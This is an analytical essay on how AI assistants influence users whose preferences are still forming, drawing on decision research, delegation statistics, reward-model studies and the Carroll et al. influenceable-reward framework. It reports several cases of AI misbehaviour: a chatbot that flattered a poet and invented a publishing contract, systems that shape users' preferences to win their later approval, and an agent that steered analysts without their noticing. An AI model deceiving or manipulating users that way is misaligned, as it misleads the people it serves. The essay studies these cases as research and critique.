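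The evidence that conflict between options makes people postpone decisions is weaker than it once looked. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson, 2023) reported 40 replications with 26,703 people in total, and the results cast doubt on whether extra options or harder trade-offs reliably make people defer. Simonson had co-supervised Dhar's doctoral dissertation, so he wasn't a hostile critic.

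People may also postpone a decision just because it is important. In the seven experiments of *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (2015), people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when waiting brought no material benefit and cost them money. They did not do this when one option was clearly better. *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* reports that time pressure made people less likely to defer, but only when a choice involved a lot of conflict.

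The man might therefore put off his decision because it is important, then make it on Thursday night because the offer expires on Friday. He can't tell from his reluctance or his hurry whether waiting is worthwhile.

### When waiting pays

Waiting is worthwhile when acting now would be hard to undo and the user could learn something that would change their choice. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

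Suppose the new employer will tell him in a week whether he can work partly from home, and he thinks yes and no are equally likely. If the answer is yes, moving would be as good for him as gaining $20,000. If it is no, moving would be as bad as losing $16,000. Staying counts as zero. If he accepts today and can't get his old job back, his average gain is

½ × $20,000 − ½ × $16,000 = $2,000

If he waits, he can accept after a yes and stay after a no, so his average gain is

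½ × $20,000 + ½ × $0 = $10,000

Waiting is worth $8,000 more than accepting today. The advantage depends on the details:

| Situation | Accept today | Wait a week | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| He can't go back to his old job | $2,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| He can go back, at a cost of $3,000 | $8,500 | $10,000 | $1,500 |
| He can't go back, but moving would still be worth $4,000 after a no | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
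| He can't go back, and there is a one-in-five chance that the employer withdraws the offer while he waits | $2,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 |

In general, let p be the chance of good news, G his gain from moving after good news, and L his loss from moving after bad news. If waiting is free and the offer stays open, its value is

min(pG, (1 − p)L)

On average, he would forgo pG by turning the job down today, or lose (1 − p)L by accepting it. If he couldn't wait, he would choose the option with the smaller average loss, so waiting saves him that amount.

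An assistant that suggests waiting should be able to tell the user what they might learn, when they would learn it, and how it could change their decision. It should also check that any offer the user is considering will still be open then.

He can't complete the calculation because he doesn't know how good or bad each outcome would be. He will learn about the job from the employer's answer, but he could wait a month and be no closer to knowing how much he would miss Sunday lunch with his mother.

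### Trying an option first

A trial can help him form a preference when waiting at home would not. He might rent a room in the new city for two weeks, or ask his current employer for unpaid leave so that he can start the new job without resigning. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, accept that people often have good reason to pay for the chance to change their minds. A few days with a car, for example, teach a buyer a lot about owning it. They think this chance could be especially valuable to someone who must choose a home, a job or a partner without knowing much about the options.

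The trial has to test what he is unsure about. He would learn more about living in the city from a wet working week, followed by a four-hour drive to his mother's and four hours back, than from a sunny weekend of museums. Likewise, the hiker could borrow or hire boots and walk through mud to learn about lugs.

A trial can also push him towards one option. If it continues until he cancels it, moving becomes the default. After three months he may have a lease, new colleagues and an awkward conversation ahead if he leaves. An assistant that proposes a trial should help him decide beforehand when it will end and what he wants to find out.

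People may like what they have chosen less when they can still change it. Gilbert and Ebert taught Harvard students to print photographs, then had each student keep one of two favourite prints and give the other up. Some students could swap the prints during the next few days, and others had to make a final choice. Those who could swap grew less fond of the print they had kept than those who couldn't, although only one student asked to swap. Other students predicted that the chance to swap would make no difference to how they would feel.

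The students knew in advance whether they could swap, so those making a final choice may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert removed this problem in a second experiment, where students chose a poster before learning whether they could exchange it. Fifteen minutes later, students who couldn't exchange their poster had moved it up by an average of 0.7 places in a ranking of nine, while those who could exchange it had hardly moved it. When Gilbert and Ebert described this experiment to 89 other people, 66% said they would rather be in the group that could exchange the poster.

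Someone who can't undo a choice has a reason to look for its good points. *Reversible decisions* (2013) reports three studies that support this explanation. After a reversible choice, people more easily thought of the chosen option's flaws and the rejected option's merits than after an irreversible one.

These experiments were small and only tested choices about pictures, and the main comparison in the photography study included only 25 students. Even if the effect also applies to jobs, it isn't a good reason to rush the man into an irreversible decision. He might become fonder of the new city because he couldn't leave, but he might have become just as fond of his current one if he had decided to stay. During a trial, it helps if he notices what is wrong with his choice.

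Keeping a choice open is more of a problem once the user has nothing left to learn. For example, an assistant that remembers a hiker's boot purchase could ask her every week whether she is still happy with the boots and remind her that she can return them. She would probably keep finding faults in a perfectly good pair.

### When the user says "just decide for me"

Suppose the hiker has described her walks and her budget, and the assistant has explained lugs and shown her three pairs of boots. If she then says, "Just pick one," the assistant should pick one. She has decided what the boots are for, the assistant knows more than she does about which pair suits that purpose, and she can return them if the choice is wrong. Replying that the choice is personal would withhold the help she asked for.

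Delegating can be an autonomous choice. People let a friend order dinner or an accountant choose a pension fund, perhaps because they have better uses for their attention. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, citing children who follow their parents' guidance and adults who willingly enter relationships where they give up some authority. In their view, deference is harmful when the person ends up with false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values.

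The man choosing a city can also say "just decide for me", as the hiker can. The assistant can pick a boot by applying the hiker's goals, but to pick a city it has to decide how much the man's mother counts against his career, which he doesn't know himself. If it answers without telling him that it made this judgment, he may think it worked out the answer from what he said.

He may still have a good reason to ask. Perhaps he would accept either city and would rather have any answer than lie awake for another month. Some students in Agranov and Ortoleva's lottery experiments likewise paid to let a simulated coin choose for them. But unlike a coin, an assistant can favor one option even when nobody has assigned it a side, like the agent in the farming trial.

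### Delegation in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues provide the best evidence of how often people hand such decisions to an assistant. They studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A smaller model first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest, and the researchers saw summaries of common patterns instead of individual conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one step of human ratings on a four-step scale.

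They looked for three kinds of what they call disempowerment potential:

- **Reality distortion potential:** the assistant could lead the user to believe something false, for example by confirming a delusion.
- **Value judgment distortion potential:** the user delegates moral judgments, or their understanding of their own values, to the assistant. A moderate case is someone who regularly asks it to judge right and wrong, as in "tell me if I'm a good person". A severe case is someone who trusts only its ethical guidance.
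- **Action distortion potential:** the user largely delegates actions or decisions that depend on values. Asking "should I send this now?" is mild. Regularly handing over some significant decisions is moderate, and handing over many decisions across different parts of life is severe.

The text accompanying Anthropic's summary of the research gives approximate rates at each level:

| Distortion potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
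|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Delegating actions was the most common of the three at the mild and moderate levels and the least common at the severe level. Many people hand over some of their decisions, but very few hand over most of them.

The cases were concentrated in personal matters. Sharma and colleagues report that about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, though the chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

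In the action cases, the assistant most often wrote a complete script. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest, and the assistant supplied exact wording, emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before sending. Many users appeared to send the messages with little or no change, and some later said they regretted it. One group of about 50 cases included remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

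Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm. They couldn't confirm that users came to harm, because they can't see users' values or what most users did after closing the conversation. They found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600, and no such signs that anyone had adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own. These figures probably miss many cases, because a user who regrets a message may never tell the assistant. The signs can also produce false positives, since a man may regret a breakup message because it went badly, even if it expressed exactly what he felt.

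The ratings also can't distinguish sensible delegation from harmful delegation. Someone who regularly asks an assistant to make significant decisions is rated moderate whether he is exhausted and easily manipulated or has thought carefully about what to delegate. Anthropic points out that users sought these answers and that the assistant usually wasn't pushing them in a particular direction. Manipulation is therefore a poor description of most cases, but this doesn't show that users were content with what they had given up.

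Users tended to like these conversations. Sharma and colleagues assessed more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted on a distorted value judgment or against their own values. It stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they still believed them. People who leave ratings aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Still, a developer who trained an assistant on such ratings could end up rewarding it for taking over people's decisions.

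Sharma and colleagues tested this risk with a preference model (also called a reward model). They wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt an assistant into taking over, for example by having the user ask what to do, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. The replies that the preference model scored highest were about as likely to take over as a typical reply. The preference model had learned to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged taking over.

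The program that judged these replies was unreliable. It sometimes passed one reply and failed another that gave identical advice, only because the first added something like "but you know best". It could also pass a reply that refused to answer. An assistant trained to pass such a program's checks might learn to tell users that the decision is theirs, whether or not this helps them make it.

### When deferral helps and when it abandons the user

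Handing the decision back helps the man if it leaves him better able to make it. The assistant might tell him, "I'd lean towards staying, but only because I'm guessing that Sundays with your mother matter more to you than this promotion. If that sounds wrong, I'd lean the other way." It could then suggest that he ask before Friday whether he could work from home. This reply takes his request seriously and shows him which judgment the assistant has made for him, so he can reject it.

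The same approach works for messages. If he decides to go and asks for a letter telling his mother, the assistant can first ask what he most wants her to know. His answer may be only a clumsy sentence, such as "I'll still be there on Sundays when I can." The assistant can build the letter around that sentence, which makes him less likely to feel later that someone else wrote it. If he asks for a letter to his landlord, the assistant should write it without asking this first.

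Handing a decision back can be dangerous when the user is in no condition to make it. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or a threat to safety, in about one in 300 conversations. They argue that in a crisis, immediate safety should come before the user's independence. Someone who is thinking of suicide and asks what to do tonight needs clear directions to help, and asking them to explore their values could delay that help.

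An assistant that keeps deferring can also gradually abandon the user. Suppose the man has learned that he can't work from home, spent a fortnight in the new city, and weighed his options twice. He still can't choose, and the offer expires tomorrow. Telling him again that it depends on his values gives him nothing new. The assistant can repeat which option it leans toward and the guess behind that, or offer to toss a coin. If the toss comes out in favor of moving and he feels disappointed, he can still stay.

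## When it is acceptable to influence a preference that is still forming

An assistant influences the man with the job offer if it tells him which way it leans, and also if it draws up a table or suggests that he wait. The usual way to justify such influence is to say that it helped him get what he wanted. Three plausible claims make that justification hard to use here:

1. An assistant should serve the user's preferences.
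2. On some questions, the user has no preference before the conversation.
3. Whatever the assistant does on those questions helps to create one.

If all three are true, the user's satisfaction with the result can't by itself justify what the assistant did, because he might have been just as pleased with the other city.

The first claim is true but incomplete. The man also has an interest in hearing the truth, in not being steered for someone else's profit, and in making up his own mind. He has these interests whichever city he ends up preferring, so an assistant can respect them before he prefers either.

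The second claim is true of fewer requests than it seems. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze et al., 2026) describes three things that can happen to a person's aim during a conversation with an AI system. A researcher who knows her paper's main point but can't phrase it may find the words, which reveals an aim she already had. One who wants a "persuasive" paper may work out that this means a clear and rigorous one, which refines her aim. A designer who wanted a minimalist look may decide, after seeing some versions, that accessibility matters more, which forms a new aim. The second claim is false in the first case, partly true in the second and true in the third. The hiker's preference about lugs probably refines her wish to stay upright, while the man may be forming a new aim.

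Earlier sections gave plenty of evidence for the third claim, but an assistant can help create a preference without determining it. The man's mother and his employer influence him too. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies, and that such feedback doesn't always escalate. If he asks three times about flats in the new city, he may increasingly want to move, or he may only be following up on what the assistant told him.

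Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe a similar problem, in which a cafeteria director has to decide where to put the food. Customers tend to take whatever is most prominent, so she can't just give them what they would have chosen anyway. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should pick the arrangement she thinks will make customers best off. An assistant that follows this advice still needs a way to tell what "best off" means.

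### Better off by the user's own judgment

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, separates three kinds of case. In the first, people already have a clear preference, and a nudge helps them satisfy it. In the second, people lack self-control, and a nudge helps them overcome this. In the third, people would be content with either of two outcomes, or the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer.

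Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary. A scheme automatically enrols her in a cheap "Bronze" health plan. She likes it and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world, the scheme enrols her in a different plan, and she prefers that one.

The economist Robert Sugden objects that the scheme can't use Mary's judgment to decide where to enrol her, because her judgment depends on where it enrols her. As *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019) summarises his argument, a useful standard has to settle disagreements between one person's judgments in different contexts. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their own phrase. The loose reading covers many nudges but no longer rules out paternalism. The strict reading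 requires that people really do want to make the choices the nudge favours, which is true in far fewer cases. Sugden (2017) adds that *Nudge* would have been less persuasive if it had kept to either reading.

The standard still rules out the scheme enrolling Mary in a plan she would dislike whichever plan she started with. A boot that hurts the hiker also fails the standard, however warmly the assistant described it. But the man might come to approve of either city, and then the standard permits both.

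### What an error-free self would want

*Nudge* describes bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. An assistant could therefore try to work out what the user would want under those conditions.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and never explains how that agent thinks. One of their examples is the endowment effect, in which people value a mug more highly once they own it. Even if this is irrational, it doesn't show whether the owners' price is too high or everyone else's is too low. In another example, workers chose a snack to receive a week later, and were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when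 most people are hungrier. The time of day is a poor reason to choose a Mars bar over an apple for next week, but that doesn't show that they truly prefer the apple.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying one energy company more for exactly the same product that another sells for less. The hiker's case is close to this. If she buys shallow lugs for a muddy path because nobody explained lugs to her, she has made a mistake by her own standards.

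*The econ within or the econ above* defends the standard by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how well someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns how well their attitudes fit together. It argues that an account based on structural rationality doesn't need an inner agent. This is a good reply to the charge of bad psychology, but it helps the man very little, because moving and staying could each fit well with the rest of what he values.

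### Keeping options open

In his book *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden proposes to stop trying to reconstruct hidden preferences. Collins writes in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* that Sugden wants to replace utilitarianism as the moral basis of economics with contractarianism, which looks for arrangements that each person could agree to. On this view, people have good reason to want more opportunities even if they don't yet know which ones they will use. An assistant that followed it would include staying among the man's options, tell him he could ask about working from home, and never let an irreversible refusal go out by default.

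The cafeteria shows the weakness of this standard. Every arrangement of the counter offers the same food, so the director can't use a rule about opportunities to decide what to put first. An assistant could list every boot in the shop, always with a sponsor's at the top, and still leave every option open. The rule is still valuable when the assistant is unsure what the user wants, because keeping options open lets the user correct the assistant's mistakes.

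### Which self should the assistant serve?

Asking the man in a year whether he is glad he moved may not show whether the influence was acceptable, because the influence could also have shaped his answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so she ends up eating badly and is truly content.

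To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the person's possible states of mind, including any beliefs, moods and preferences that affect how they judge events.
- A, the actions open to the AI system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a changes the world from s to s′ and the person's mind from θ to θ′.
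- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to that event.

A dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has a reward function for each state of mind a person can be in, whereas a standard Markov decision process has only one. Each of these functions can also score events that happen while the person is in a different state of mind.

The main example is Bob. In each round, an AI system either does nothing or shows him conspiracy theories. Seeing them makes him a believer, and he goes back to normal if the system does nothing. Normally, he rates doing nothing +10 and showing conspiracy theories −100. As a believer, he rates doing nothing −100 and showing conspiracy theories +100.

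Suppose Bob starts out ordinary and there are three rounds. The system could never influence him, start in the second round, or start at once:

| Who scores the rounds | Never | From round two | From round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | +30 | −190 | −300 |
| Bob as he is in each round | +30 | +10 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +30 | +100 | +300 |

For instance, if the system starts in round two, ordinary Bob scores the first round +10 and the second −100. By the third round he is a believer and scores it +100, so the middle row totals +10.

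The three rows rank the policies in three different orders. The system should never influence Bob if we go by his initial preferences, but should begin at once if we go by his final ones. A rule based on later endorsement therefore rewards any manipulation that succeeds. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this rule, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

If Bob later regrets what the system did, even though it has shaped his preferences, his regret counts heavily against the system, much more than his approval would count in its favor.

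A user's initial preferences aren't a safe guide either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate the life. If it served only his original ambition, it would still keep him writing. Similarly, if Bob had already been a believer when the system first learned his preferences, the system would have kept him one.

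The middle row adds up the scores as Bob goes along, which assumes that both Bobs use the same scale. Ordinary Bob could protect himself by changing his −100 to −1,000, and Bob the believer could then raise his own score. The total also depends on the number of rounds counted. After two rounds, never influencing Bob scores +20 and influencing him from the start scores 0.

Carroll and colleagues assign the same scores to Bob's case and to that of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to keep nudging her. Many people would favor Diana's later preference and Bob's earlier one. No rule based only on the scores can do both, because the scores are identical. The difference must lie in something the model leaves out, such as whether the claims Bob saw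 were true, or whether Diana could see what the trainer was doing and tell it to stop.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing what such a system should optimise. Each either encouraged undesirable influence in some cases or was too cautious to be practical. The most cautious, ParetoUD, lets the system act only if every possible self would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only option that passes is to do nothing. In the man's case, it isn't clear what doing nothing would be, because if the assistant stays silent until the offer expires, he stays where he is.

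### Judging the process

Since no single version of the user can settle whether the influence is acceptable, it is more promising to judge it by how the preference formed. The influence should be truthful and visible to the user, and it should not serve someone else's interest at the user's expense. The user should also be able to contest it by questioning the assistant's reasons, asking for other reasons or redirecting the conversation. Some companies' policies and some laws on manipulation make similar distinctions.

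Fourati and colleagues argue that influence becomes manipulation when a system steers someone while undermining their ability to recognise, inspect, contest or redirect what it is doing. They don't object to influence itself.

Assistants can fail the test of openness without anyone intending it. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) describes 20 questions whose right answer depends on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. With neutral notes in memory, models picked an option for the user in at most 3% of answers. With a stored note that the user liked short answers, Gemini did so in 38% and DeepSeek in 33%, while Luna stayed at 3%. In a version of the test with a planted preference, Gemini told a parent of two young children to take the train to Edinburgh instead of flying. It mentioned the carbon footprint and said that trains were usually easier with children,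 but left out the trade-off. A user who had forgotten the note, or never knew about it, could not tell why the answer was so decisive.

Some people object even to open influence. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others wanted the AI to be impartial. An assistant can't avoid influencing them entirely, but it can wait to make a recommendation until they ask.

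The obvious objection to this standard is that two fair processes can produce opposite results. The man might stay if an honest assistant began with what he would miss, but leave if another began with what he would gain. If he had no preference to begin with, though, neither result goes against what he wanted. He can reasonably ask that either assistant also help him see the other side.

A more worrying problem is that people often miss influence they could have noticed. The analysts in the farming trial could read every argument their agent made, but few mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. Telling people about a default also does little to weaken its effect. A process is contestable only if the user knows there is something to object to and the assistant makes objecting easy.

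Even so, this standard is easier to check than the others, because a developer can tell whether an assistant told the truth and showed the alternatives without first knowing what the user really wanted. It doesn't determine which boots to show first, but the assistant can use the hiker's own goals to decide that. The man needs the standard more because he has no such goal.

### Choices that change the person who chooses

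Imagining his future more carefully may not resolve the man's problem. The philosopher L. A. Paul explains why in her 2014 account of transformative experience, which Ji (2026) draws on in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something they couldn't have known beforehand. It is personally transformative if it also changes what they value or who they take themselves to be.

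Moving to the new city could do both. After five years there, he may care more about his profession and need his old friends less, or he may have learned how much those Sundays with his mother meant. He can't fully judge that life now because he doesn't know what it is like. If he moves, he will judge it with values that the move helped to form, which would differ from the values he would have if he stayed. His present self may also have no score to give, whereas every self in Bob's example has one.

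His decision can still be reasonable. Agnes Callard's 2018 book on aspiration describes how people work towards values they only partly understand. Someone may take a demanding job because he admires people who do that work well, before he can say what they see in it. He learns to appreciate it by doing it, comparing himself with others, and sometimes finding that he was wrong. On this account, lacking a settled preference isn't a fault that the assistant should rush to correct. The assistant could suggest that he spend a day with the new team, or talk to someone who made a similar move and regretted it.

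Aspiration also leaves people open to flattery. Ji retells the case of a man in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts as a security guard and wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised the poems and then promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and a 30% royalty. It named a place where he could meet the agent, but no agent came because the chatbot had made everything up. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took them by train to the company's office in Hangzhou. The lies alone make what the chatbot did wrong, but they did particular damage because he was still working out whether he could be a poet.

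Ji borrows three terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit for the ways people enter a new life. Someone who opts makes a major, hard-to-reverse choice as their own, aware of the life they are giving up. Someone who converts adopts a new outlook under pressure that overrides their own agency. Someone who drifts makes a series of small decisions without seeing where they lead. The man would drift if he let the assistant book a viewing, then hold a flat, then draft his resignation. He might still be happy there, but Ji argues that this wouldn't show he had really chosen that life.

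### Three proposals from 2026

Kanwal and Tran, Ji, and Fourati and colleagues agree that an assistant can't avoid shaping what people want. They set different limits on this influence, and none reports testing a proposal on users.

Kanwal and Tran would have the system improve its best estimate of a person's wellbeing, subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not set someone's momentary wants against their deeper commitments.
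- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not reject the result when they look back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** it should not change their preferences too much or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment:** the less certain it is about what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

The third constraint compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀:

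Σ d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]) ≤ B

Here d is the distance between the two at time t, and B is the total influence allowed. A second limit caps the distance at any one time.

The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose the assistant tells the man, truthfully, that the new employer is close to bankruptcy, and his chance of accepting falls from 60% to 10%. The assistant has moved him by 50 percentage points if the baseline is no conversation, but not at all if the baseline is a well-informed friend who would have told him the same thing. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the baseline depends on the setting, and suggest a human tutor as a possible comparison in education. They also accept that a no-intervention baseline is a poor guide when addiction or discrimination has already shaped what someone wants. They criticise ParetoUD because doing nothing always passes it, but using their own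 constraint raises much the same question of what to compare the system with.

Ji is less concerned with the amount of influence than with false certainty, and proposes three duties. Existential honesty requires a system to admit what it can't predict, which values its advice assumes, and which alternatives it makes harder to see. Ecological rationality means fitting advice to the person's circumstances. Someone with savings and experienced friends can treat a career suggestion as one opinion among several, while someone without them may rely on it to decide what to do. Counterfactual reparation means keeping a record of the assumptions behind the advice and helping people return to a path that bad advice led them to abandon. Because a chatbot can't restore a job that someone quit, this last duty falls largely on companies and institutions.

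Fourati and colleagues argue that a system can't skip the process of forming a preference, even if it can predict the result. In their example, someone asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop but would come to prefer a cosy neighbourhood café after seeing several versions. If a system predicts this and draws the café at once, the person may reject it because they haven't yet made the comparisons that would have changed their mind. If the system wins them over with an argument, Fourati and colleagues say the argument has carried out the same process of forming the preference, only faster. They also warn of "target collapse", in which a system leads different people towards the same few aims. This could begin with behaviour like that of the agent in the farming trial, which nearly always made the same choices when left to itself.

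The proposals conflict most clearly over speed and prediction. If a single honest argument from the assistant changes the man's mind in an evening, Kanwal and Tran's limit might forbid it, while Fourati and colleagues could accept it if he could examine the argument and reject it. A slow campaign of true but one-sided remarks might stay within Kanwal and Tran's limit, but Fourati and colleagues would consider it manipulation if it kept him from noticing what the assistant was doing. Kanwal and Tran want systems to forecast how a person's preferences will change, but Ji doubts that the man can learn from any forecast what it will mean to become the person who lives in the new city.

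The limit on speed seems useful as a warning, since a large, sudden change is a good reason to look at what the assistant said. It works less well as a rule, because it applies equally to the news about the bankruptcy and to a sales trick that moved him just as far.

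## Rules for choosing what to do

An assistant could meet any of these standards and still not know whether to ask the hiker a question, show her some boots or just pick a pair. One way to decide is to estimate how much of her time each option would take and how likely it is to lead to a bad choice.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a scheduling program from Microsoft Research. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated how likely she was to want an appointment in her calendar. It could then fill in the appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

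Horvitz compares these actions by their expected value. Let p be the probability that the user wants the appointment, and let u be the value of an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected value of acting is

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form, and the program should do whatever scores highest. Suppose the outcomes have these values:

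| What the program does | She wants the appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fills it in | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Asks first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Does nothing | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The program should fill in the appointment if the probability that the user wants it is above 80%, do nothing if it is below 20%, and ask if it is in between. At 50%, asking has an expected value of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for acting and 0.55 for doing nothing. The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is concentrating on something else, filling in an unwanted appointment might be worth 0 instead of 0.4, and the program should then be 89% sure before it acts.

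Horvitz adds that when a program is uncertain, it should do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify the day an email referred to, it opened the calendar to the most likely week.

This method works because the user either wants the appointment or doesn't, and can say which. But if a hiker has no view on boot lugs, her answer to a question about them may be of little use, and the assistant could instead show her some boots and explain them.

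### Comparing defaults, questions and examples

Suppose an assistant can set a default, ask a question, or show examples with explanations. The following numbers are only illustrative. A default costs the user no effort and fits 70% of users. A question costs 1 and leads to the right option 90% of the time if she has formed a preference, but only 60% of the time if she hasn't. Examples cost 2 and succeed 85% of the time. If c is the cost of a move, s its success rate and L the loss from a wrong option, then

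expected cost = c + (1 − s) × L

| Move | Expected cost if L = 10 | Expected cost if L = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 3 | 12 |
| Question, preference formed | 2 | 5 |
| Question, preference unformed | 5 | 17 |
| Examples with explanations | 3.5 | 8 |

Asking a question is the best move when the user has already formed a preference. If she hasn't, it is the worst, because she improvises an answer that leads to the wrong option more often than the default does. For this user, the default is best when the penalty for a mistake is 10, and showing examples is best when it is 40. Examples become better than the default once the penalty exceeds about 13.

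The assistant often can't tell whether the user has formed a preference. If examples work equally well either way and the penalty for a mistake is 10, the assistant should ask only when it is more than two-thirds sure that she has a preference, and otherwise use the default. If the penalty is 40 instead, it should ask only when it is more than three-quarters sure, and otherwise show examples.

Being able to undo a mistake helps only if the user notices it. Suppose a mistake costs 40 if she never notices, but only 3 if she does, because she can exchange the boots. If she notices a fraction n of mistakes, the average cost of one is

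3n + 40(1 − n)

The default is then better than examples only if she would notice more than about 72% of mistakes, the rate at which both have an expected loss of 4. A boot that pinches passes this test easily, but a program that silently keeps customers' old addresses doesn't, even though its owner could fix it in seconds.

### What "right" means when there was no preference

A success rate of 85% implies that someone can tell which option was right. If the hiker has no preference about lugs, her goals can determine which boot is right. The right boot keeps her upright on the paths she plans to walk, at a price she can afford. Someone who knows boots could check this without asking her.

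Nobody can check the tone of a personal essay in this way. A developer might count a draft as right if the writer picks it from several fair alternatives and picks it again when their order changes. That would show she has formed a stable preference, though a different set of drafts might have led her to a different one.

Neither method works for the man with the job offer, because he could develop a stable preference for either city. The comparison can still count mistakes that would be bad whichever city he came to prefer, such as missing the deadline by accident, relying on an incorrect rent figure, or never finding out that he could have worked from home. An assistant can help him avoid these mistakes without deciding where he should live.

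If an option counted as right whenever the user was happy with it afterwards, an assistant could raise its success rate just by becoming more persuasive. If a sales pitch left 95% of users content with the default, the default's expected loss when L is 40 would appear to fall from 12 to 2, and the assistant would have no reason to show anyone an alternative.

### What companies and the law already require

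OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, gives advice on clarifying questions much like Horvitz's. The assistant should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of asking, and should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help. For example, if a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume Rochester, New York, and offer to look at another Rochester instead. But if a user wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband, it should first ask whether she wants it to be romantic, funny or a mix of both.

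The advice about the card works if she has a tone in mind. If she has never thought about it, she may say "a mix" only because the assistant offered it, and three short openings in different styles would probably help her more than a question. The guidance on clarifying questions doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

OpenAI also tells its models to avoid trivial questions by assuming that users want roughly what an "average, reasonable human being" would want. This is sensible for spelling, but it helps less with a choice like lug depth, where the average person has no preference that the assistant could assume the user shares. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference. That description fits users who haven't stated their preference better than users who haven't formed one.

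OpenAI's Model Spec forbids an assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. OpenAI says steering can include psychological manipulation, selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts. It has also said it aims to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. But an assistant can favour one side without having an agenda, as the agent in the farming trial did when nobody had assigned it a side, and it isn't clear that OpenAI's rule covers this.

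Developers who build on OpenAI's models can also restrict what the assistant tells users. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a shop tells its assistant not to bring up other stores' products, and OpenAI expects the assistant to comply. A hiker using that assistant won't learn from it about a better boot sold elsewhere.

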